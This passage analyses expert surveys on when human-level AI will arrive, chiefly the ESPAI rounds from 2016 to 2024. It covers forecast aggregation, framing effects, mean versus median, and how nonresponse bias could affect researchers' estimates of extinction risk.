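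Grace and colleagues combine the answers in two steps. First, they fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's answers, such as a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090. The curve gives a probability of HLMI by any given year. Then they average all the respondents' curves, year by year. The "50 percent date" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches one half. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require choices by the analyst, so the date depends partly on the method. ESPAI's dates are therefore easier to compare with one another than with those of other surveys.

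### The date for human-level AI

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, even though language models had grown from a specialty into one of the field's main subjects since the earlier survey.

A separate survey from late 2019 also suggests that opinion was stable. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues again questioned NeurIPS and ICML authors, but asked when machines would perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is less demanding than "every task". Overall, respondents gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2060. Zhang and colleagues calculated the 2016 survey's date as 2058, and the difference was not statistically significant. The looser definition should have produced an earlier date if opinion had stayed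 the same, so researchers may have become slightly more cautious between the surveys, or may not have paid much attention to the definition.

Then, in October 2023, the date fell to 2047.

| Survey year | Who answered | Answers | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 |
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
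| 2016 (ESPAI) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 296 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 (ESPAI) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 (ESPAI) | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2024 (ESPAI) | Authors at top venues | 1,580 | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 |

The change in 2023 is even clearer when measured in years remaining. Respondents in 2016 expected to wait about 45 years for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Those in 2022 expected to wait about 37 years, a drop only slightly larger than the time between the surveys. In 2023 the expected wait was 24 years. The date for a 10 percent chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027, so researchers mostly changed their estimates for the middle of the century, not the chance they gave to a very early arrival.

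The dates for FAOL changed less consistently. They rose by 28 years, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell by 48 years to 2116 in 2023. Someone looking only at this question in 2022 would have concluded that researchers were growing more skeptical.

### Did researchers change their minds in 2023?

ESPAI does not follow the same people from one round to the next, so its forecast dates can change because opinion changes or because different people answer. There was an obvious reason to suspect a change in respondents in 2023, because the sampling frame had grown from two venues to six and the number of respondents had almost quadrupled.

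Grace and colleagues checked for this by comparing respondents from the four new venues with those from the original two, and found that their opinions were similar. The shift also appeared among respondents who received the fixed-probabilities format, where a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). A different mix of formats could not have caused the shift either. Respondents given fixed years predicted later dates, as in earlier rounds, but even they put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

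Differences between countries are another possible source of error. In all three rounds, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the Asian group expected it in about 30 years and the North American group in about 74. If one survey included many more of the Asian group, its forecast would be earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. Because the venues were similar, this probably doesn't explain all thirteen years, but it could explain some of them.

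Zhang and colleagues contacted participants from the 2016 survey again, which let them compare some of the same people's answers over time. In this group, the 50 percent date moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift was slightly larger than the one in 2023 and in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant because the group included only a few dozen people. The 2023 shift is stronger evidence because it is based on more than a thousand answers.

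A real change in researchers' views is the more likely explanation for most of the fall. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and GPT-4 the following March, which gave researchers reason to revise their forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had also shifted toward earlier dates. These methods do not use ESPAI's sample, but they are not fully independent of the survey, because the people behind them follow the same news and read one another's forecasts.

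It is less clear that researchers were responding to faster progress. The speed-up in Epoch AI's index dates from 2024, after the survey. The milestone forecasts also moved little. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date came forward by one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Tasks only a few years away have little room to move, but one year is still small compared with thirteen. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their estimates for particular tasks. A chatbot that could discuss almost any subject may have made general machine intelligence seem closer, even to researchers whose forecasts for tasks such as folding laundry had barely changed. Two widely publicized letters about AI risk and much talk of regulation came in the same months, and these could have influenced researchers without giving them new information about the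 technology.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. The headline of the results describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This indicates that researchers' expectations had moved earlier again, but the headline doesn't give a date for HLMI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach one of the milestones, solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000.) According to Todd, an AI system seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. The forecast was later than the date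 the previous year's respondents had given for HLMI, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because a machine could outperform every living mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them had solved.

Because the 2024 results were published after a delay, they may not reflect current opinion. The respondents answered near the start of the recent speed-up, three months after the first reasoning models appeared and before most of the gains those models have made on Epoch AI's index.

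### Has progress become faster?

Predicted dates for human-level AI are only indirect evidence about the pace of progress, since a researcher can expect HLMI soon either because the field is moving fast or because little remains to be done. ESPAI respondents also assess the pace directly. They name the area of AI they have worked in longest and say whether progress there was faster in the first or second half of their time in it.

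In 2016, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10 percent said the first. The figures were 56 and 18 percent in 2022, and 60 and 17 percent in 2023. About a quarter in each round noticed no clear difference. If "progressing steadily" means at a constant rate, most respondents in every round did not agree with the 2015 letter, because they thought progress was speeding up.

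There are reasons to discount these answers somewhat, because people remember recent advances better than old ones, and researchers tend to move into areas that are doing well, so the typical respondent works in a field on the rise. The question also doesn't measure how much faster progress became. But memory bias should affect every round, and the share reporting a speed-up was lower in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, when neural networks had just transformed one subfield after another.

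Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they entered it, then projected that pace forward. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in eight years, for example, would need another 24 to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years.

This is somewhat shorter than the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI, even though the projection assumes no acceleration and most respondents had reported some. Allowing for acceleration would widen the gap. One explanation is that each projection concerns a single area, whereas HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, so its timing depends on the slowest area. An image recognition researcher can reasonably think the field is close to human level there and still expect automating plumbing to take decades.

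The survey asked respondents how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if the field had received only half as much of one input: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger sets of training data, funding, or better algorithms. Respondents thought that halving any of the five would have slowed progress substantially. The inputs are hard to separate, though, since funding pays for both computers and researchers. If the respondents are right, progress would slow but not stop when spending levels off.

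### The chance of an explosive acceleration

The main reason to think the pace could change drastically is that AI might take over its own development. ESPAI presented respondents with the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within less than five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. Asked how likely this argument was to hold, the median respondent chose "even chance", defined as 41 to 60 percent, in both 2022 and 2023.

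Respondents also estimated what would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that the worldwide rate of technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10 percent after two years and 60 percent after thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered it a substantial possibility.

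The answers to the first two questions seem somewhat inconsistent. Someone who sees an even chance of progress becoming ten times faster in under five years might be expected to put the chance of this within two years above 20 percent, though the shorter period could explain the lower figure. People may also find an argument plausible when they read it but give it less weight when they forecast.

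Between 2016 and 2023, the only one of these medians to change was the chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of HLMI, which rose from 50 to 60 percent. Researchers came to expect HLMI more than a decade sooner, but their view of what would follow it stayed almost the same. Compared with 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to become automatable later, and the work of AI researchers earlier.

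### Will scaling up current methods be enough?

In March 2025 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, published the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey with 475 responses, 67 percent from academics and 19 percent from people in companies. The survey asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches", which means training larger models with more data and computing power, would produce AGI. Seventy-six percent of respondents said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

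The AAAI question was about the method for reaching AGI and included no date, but news coverage often treated the result as a verdict that AGI was far away. A researcher who expects a new idea to arrive in 2030 and HLMI to follow in 2040 could answer "very unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still expect HLMI sooner than the median ESPAI respondent. Most of the AAAI respondents worked in universities, where few people can train the largest models and many study alternatives to them. They therefore have less direct experience of scaling than employees of AI companies, but also less reason to promote it.

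The AAAI's result is hard to check against later events because "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. Reasoning models use the same kind of neural network as earlier models, but their training relies much more on reinforcement learning. People who count this as scaling can say that current approaches have gone much further since March 2025 than the majority expected, while people who count it as a new method can say the majority was right that one was needed. The survey does show that most of these researchers did not think scaling up the methods behind the field's recent progress would lead to general intelligence, which substantially qualifies any consensus that AI is advancing steadily.

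### How widely the answers spread

Respondents' individual forecast curves were scattered across the whole century in both the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys. Reporting a single date for each survey hides this spread and gives the impression that researchers roughly agree. The 2023 forecast's narrower confidence interval can strengthen that impression, but Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because the larger sample measures the average more precisely, not because respondents had moved closer together.

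An averaged forecast may not match any respondent's view. If half the respondents were certain HLMI would arrive in 2030 and the other half were certain it would arrive in 2100, the averaged curve would jump to 50 percent in 2030 and stay there for seventy years. Real answers are less extreme, but the combined forecast still mixes each researcher's uncertainty about the date with disagreement between researchers. A combined forecast of 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047 could come from thousands of people who all hold that view, or from a few who expect HLMI very soon and many who expect it much later.

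Answers to earlier surveys varied just as widely. In Müller and Bostrom's results, the mean date for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because some respondents gave dates centuries away. Michie's respondents were divided almost equally between answers that differed by thirty years or more.

Different definitions cause part of the disagreement, since one person may picture a machine that does office work and another a robot surgeon. But Sarma and colleagues found that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and have the same information. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when such machines will arrive.

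## How far do the answers depend on the wording and the arithmetic?

When a survey asks AI researchers nearly the same question in two ways, their answers can differ by more than 50 years. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in how the same question is worded. ESPAI assigns its wordings at random, so it can measure these effects among AI researchers.

### Tasks or occupations?

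The largest framing effect in ESPAI is the gap between its forecasts for the automation of every task (HLMI) and of every occupation (FAOL).

| Survey | 50 percent date for HLMI | 50 percent date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of the dates is also odd. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the unprocessed answers from the first round. The median respondent expected a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 40 years, of machines replacing AI researchers in 50 years, and of FAOL in 90 years. Other respondents estimated the chance of each event within 20 years, and their median was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for FAOL.

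Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so the FAOL answers may allow for wars or other disasters. This can explain only a small part of the gap. By Adamczewski's calculation from the 2023 answers, the chance of FAOL reaches 20 percent in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is above 50 percent. For the assumption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of a disaster that halts AI research by then.

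The other difference is that respondents answer a series of questions about particular jobs before the FAOL question, and name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. In 2016 the median respondent gave that job an even chance of being automatable in 100 years, close to the 90 years for all jobs. Someone who has just thought of a job that could take a century to automate can hardly answer that every job will be automatable in forty years. Respondents to the HLMI question don't go through this exercise and may never think of the jobs that are hardest to automate. The FAOL answers may therefore be better considered, though a vivid example can also mislead respondents.

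The word "task" may also make respondents picture something done at a computer, while "occupation" may make them picture physical work, or employers replacing their staff, even though the survey tells them to ignore adoption. If so, the two groups forecast different events and their answers don't conflict. ESPAI has always varied the definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions together, so we can't tell from its results which of them matters. A survey that asked some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions about jobs would help settle this.

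### Dates or probabilities?

ESPAI's other large framing effect comes from whether respondents are asked for dates or probabilities. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues pointed out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that the two formats are logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the same curve. If the median respondent expects a 50 percent chance in 40 years, the median probability for 40 years should also be 50 percent, but in 2016 it was 30 percent.

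The 2023 survey found a similar gap. Respondents who named dates gave a median of 20 years for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30 percent and reached 50 percent only at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the first format alone gave a wait of 17 years (about 2040) and the second gave 34 years (about 2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two.

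AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it isn't peculiar to AI researchers. One possible cause is that asking when the chance will reach 90 percent assumes that it will, which may suggest that the event is coming. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts. The 2017 paper found no clear guidance in earlier research on forecasting, so it averaged the two, as later rounds have done.

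Averaging the two formats is reasonable when neither has a better record, but it complicates comparisons with other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for dates, the format that produces earlier forecasts. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of that survey's data not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

### One chance in how many?

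The largest framing effect comes from a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated risks to humanity's survival. The institute also asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

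In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier medians were 5 percent (1 in 20) and 2 percent (1 in 50), so the estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

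The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one caused the drop. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to convey a small risk might therefore pick a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" format than when answering with a percentage. That fits the direction of the change but seems far too weak to explain its size. The examples probably had a larger effect, because they showed respondents how small a probability can be. Very small probabilities are also awkward to write as percentages. For example, 1 in 30 million is about 0.000003%.

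This matters for ESPAI because its median respondent gives a 5 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI, such as human extinction. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think respondents mean roughly what they write. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for minuscule chances. Researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social impacts give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who haven't. As of October 2025, AI Impacts knew of no other study that had found the effect, and it is unclear whether the tiny estimates were more accurate than the usual ones.

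The first of these replies deals with rounding but not with the possibility that asking for a percentage leads people to pick numbers between 1 and 99. The third is more persuasive, since people who have thought about a risk before should be less influenced by the format when they choose a number. AI Impacts also notes that the result holds across four wordings, with medians of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. But all four ask for a percentage, so their agreement can't rule out an effect of the format. A direct test would give some AI researchers the "1 in X" version.

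Answers to the four wordings are slightly inconsistent. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The share was 51 percent when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, although the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, but the difference is much smaller than the one in the public survey.

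### From three answers to a curve

Even with a fixed wording, the analyst has to turn each respondent's three answers into a curve F(t), the probability that the event will have happened within t years. The gamma distribution that ESPAI uses has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. The analysts choose these to minimize the sum of squared errors:

Σ (p_i − F(t_i))²

Here p_i is the probability in the respondent's i-th pair and t_i is the number of years. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50, which were the median answers in the 2023 survey's date format. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 reaches those probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years, so it fits these answers well.

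The fitted curve doesn't match everyone's answers well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to thousands to 1. Squared error gives little weight to this mistake, because it counts a gap near certainty the same as an equal gap near 50 percent. He tried a measure of error that penalizes such mistakes more heavily, other standard families of curves, and a flexible type he designed to pass through all three points. None of these changes had much effect on the combined curve, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

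### Mean or median?

The method matters much more in the next step, combining the individual forecasts. Suppose five experts put the risk of some disaster at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by five, or 66 / 5 = 13.2 percent, and the expert who said 50 percent contributes 10 of those 13.2 points. If that expert had said 90 percent, the mean would be 21.2 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

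The median describes a typical respondent better than the mean does, and a few careless or exaggerated answers can't distort it. On questions with known outcomes in the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This supports combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median is more accurate than the mean.

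The mean suits someone who must act on a single probability and has no reason to trust one expert more than another. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, the chance of the disaster is 13.2 percent, and planning for 5 percent would ignore most of the danger. The median can badly mislead here. It would be zero if 51 of 100 experts put the risk at zero and the other 49 were certain of disaster.

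The choice between mean and median affects what ESPAI seems to show about researchers' worries. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5. A headline could accurately have said either that concern had dropped by about a third or that it hadn't changed. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, which suggests that the change was among the more worried half.

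Some statisticians recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n respondents and takes the nth root. This gives very low estimates more influence than the ordinary mean does. In Adamczewski's example, the ordinary mean of 1 and 10 percent is 5.5 percent, and replacing the 1 with 0.1 lowers it only to 5.05. The geometric method gives 3.2 percent for the first pair and 1.0 percent for the second.

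The method fails if anyone answers zero, because the product is then zero whatever the others answer. In the example with five experts, replacing the 0 with 0.1 percent gives a combined risk of 3.5 percent, and replacing it with one in a million gives 0.9 percent, so the result depends on what the analyst thinks the zero meant. Many ESPAI respondents answer 0 or 100 percent, so Adamczewski did not use the method for his main results.

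### Which choices move the date?

ESPAI's published dates come from the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. Averaging the years directly would give too much weight to a few enormous answers. In 2023, among respondents who named dates, the median wait for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years.

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results using the median of the probabilities instead of the mean. He also combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL, weighting them equally, because he considered them two framings of one question.

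| Answers included | Method | 20 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated 50 percent date for FAOL is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

His combined date is 26 years later than the usual headline date of 2047. Nearly all of that shift comes from including the FAOL answers, since his method and the original one give very similar 50 percent dates when applied to each question separately. Taking the median instead of the mean mainly affects the early and late parts of the curve. An early arrival looks less likely and a late one more certain, so the forecast seems more confident. With the mean, the chance of FAOL doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843, because a minority of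 respondents consider it very unlikely even centuries from now, which lowers the average.

It's hard to say whether the mean or the median is better for these data. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years. For the years 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts form two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. If a few respondents switch clusters, the median can jump from one cluster to the other, while the mean would hardly move. But the mean would fall between the clusters, at a probability few respondents gave.

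Combining HLMI and FAOL is also debatable. The combined date of 2073 is meaningful only if the two questions describe the same event, in which case reporting only HLMI ignores half the evidence. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than average it, but points out that the original analysts already average over the two answer formats. He also argues that publishing both dates separately lets readers choose the one they like. Of the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only HLMI, and none gave only FAOL.

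His most useful change was to show how widely individual forecasts varied, which doesn't depend on choosing a mean or a median. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the combined forecasts ran from a 1 to a 60 percent chance. For 2103, it ran from 25 to 100 percent. Headlines about other surveys have also left out important details. For example, the first report on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, presented predictions of how panelists would vote as if they were the probabilities of different futures.

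### Which findings hold up?

No single date for human-level AI is reliable. The 2023 survey alone gives a 50 percent chance by 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question, the answer format and how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues treat such large framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the same event, at least one of the two forecasts must be far off.

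The shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is much more robust. It appears in both the HLMI and the FAOL answers, and was statistically significant for both among respondents who named dates (p = 0.0052 for FAOL). Forecasts for all four of the specific occupations in the survey also moved earlier. The size of the shift is less certain, since it was more than three times as large for FAOL as for HLMI. A general move toward earlier dates since 2016 also has less support. Of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the first round, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

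The difference between respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America also appears whether the question is about HLMI or FAOL. In 2016, the Asian group expected both much sooner, with FAOL in about 104 years rather than 169.

Disagreement among researchers is the finding that depends least on wording or arithmetic. Mixing several wordings exaggerates the spread, but answers still vary widely among people who were asked the same question in the same format. In 2023, among respondents who estimated how long it would take to reach an even chance of HLMI, the middle 70 percent gave answers from 7 to 50 years. Among those who estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70 percent gave answers from 4 to 75 percent. Many researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts found that more than half thought their own view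 of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from that of the typical AI researcher.

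## Do the researchers who answer speak for the field?

Every survey result so far comes from researchers who chose to answer, and most of those invited did not. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six venues and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. If the other 85 percent hold different views, the results have nonresponse bias.

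### Response rates

Other surveys of AI researchers have had response rates between 4 and 31 percent. The two lowest rates were in a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Survey | People who took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
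| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,250 | 4% |

The highest response rate in the table, from Müller and Bostrom's survey, is an average of very different rates. They heard from 65 percent of the people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, which they had hosted or organized, but from only 10 percent of the Greek AI association. The conference-goers were also the most worried. On average, they put the chance that human-level machines would lead to an existential catastrophe at 24 percent, compared with 6 percent among the Greek researchers and 8 percent among the most cited authors. The published average for all respondents was 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers it to about 12 percent, so unequal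 response rates raised the published figure by about half.

ESPAI's response rate is typical. Katja Grace, who led the survey, and her colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, and an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a typical rate can still be too low. In a comment on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader using the name lilly pointed out that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for response rates above 60 percent and the *BMJ* for more than 65.

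A large sample doesn't ensure that respondents represent the field. With the 2,778 answers in ESPAI's 2023 round, chance alone would usually move a reported percentage by no more than 2 points either way, but that margin assumes the respondents are a random draw from the field. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53 percent more respondents, so it measured their average opinion more precisely. But its response rate was only 4 percent, so there is less reason to think its respondents resemble the rest of the field.

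### The worst case

Suppose a share r of the invited researchers respond, and a share p of those respondents hold some view. If q is the unknown share among everyone else, the share in the whole group is:

r × p + (1 − r) × q

With a 15 percent response rate and 60 percent of respondents holding the view, the true share is 0.09 + 0.85q, where q is the share of nonrespondents who hold it. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 9 percent, if no nonrespondents hold the view, to 94 percent, if all of them do. The gap between these bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, here 85 points, so inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. A 60 percent response rate would narrow the range to between 36 and 76 percent.

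However, the extremes would require very strange behavior. For the true share to be 9 percent, every researcher who held the view must have answered, but only about 7 percent of those who didn't hold it, making holders fifteen times as likely to respond. It is more useful to assume a plausible difference in willingness to answer. If people who hold a view are k times as likely to respond as people who don't, the true odds are the reported odds divided by k. For example, a reported share of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, so if k is 1.5, the true odds are even and the true share is 50 percent.

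The table applies this to the 60 percent example and to two findings from ESPAI's 2023 round about extremely bad outcomes of HLMI, such as human extinction.

| View | Reported | True share if k = 1.5 | If k = 2 | If k = 3 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 50% | 43% | 33% | 9% |
| At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes | 58% | 48% | 41% | 31% | 9% |
| At least a 10% chance | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% | 6% |

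Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar estimate in his reply to lilly. He thought a threefold difference in participation was implausibly large, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and gave people little reason to decide whether to take part based on their views on risk. He expected a factor closer to 1.5, about the size of the largest gaps in participation between demographic groups. The true figure behind a reported 40 percent could then be 30 or 50 percent, since the bias might be in either direction.

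Even a bias that small would matter for ESPAI's best-known result, that the median researcher gives at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If concerned researchers were 1.4 times as likely to answer as others, the 58 percent of respondents who gave at least that chance would represent only half of the field, and the field's median would be close to falling below 5 percent. The finding that a sizable minority gives at least a 10 percent chance would hold even with a much larger bias. Changes between rounds are also more reliable than the levels in any one round, as Christiano noted, because a constant bias distorts both rounds in the same way.

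### What ESPAI did about it

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it included some of the researchers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject. They also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

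They then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

These gaps distort the results only where the groups also disagree. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they supplied about 39 percent of the HLMI forecasts from people whose region is known. If they responded at the same rate as people now living in Asia, their share in a representative sample would be about 46 percent, and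 correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier.

This kind of correction works only for characteristics that someone can look up. It can't show whether, among academics of the same age and country, the worried ones were more willing to answer. Survey researchers sometimes check for this by comparing early respondents with those who needed several reminders, assuming that late respondents resemble people who never reply. Grace and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

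There is good evidence that few people left the survey once they saw the questions. In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, they could have seen three pages at most, and only the third mentions extinction. The evidence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent of respondents finished.

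### Are the respondents unusually worried?

The main published criticism is that people interested in AI risk are more willing to take the survey. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funded the 2023 round, also support work on AI risk. Lilly suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk had never opened the invitation, and reported that a computer science professor thought the results didn't match what colleagues said in conversation.

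Grace answered these criticisms in October 2025, in AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey's methods. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and mentions that a handful wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is roughly the largest share that safety specialists could make up. Removing that many of the most worried respondents would move the median to what is now the 45th percentile, where the answer to the extinction questions is still 5 percent.

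Her best argument comes from the respondents who had given the subject little or no thought and had discussed it a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5 percent. Long-standing worry about AI can hardly have drawn these people to the survey, so an excess of committed worriers does not explain the result. The result could still be biased if, among people new to the subject, those who find it silly are more likely to delete the email. The vague invitation makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, but correcting for even a modest one would push the median below 5 percent.

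Grace's evidence about the effect of the survey's reputation is mixed. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the initial response rate was 8 or 9 percent for each. She acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also don't prove that the respondents held similar opinions, since a logo could attract worried researchers and put off a similar number of skeptics. The 2016 round is more convincing, because AI Impacts was almost unknown then and the median respondent already gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

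Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. Her team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymized answers, so skeptics can check the survey themselves.

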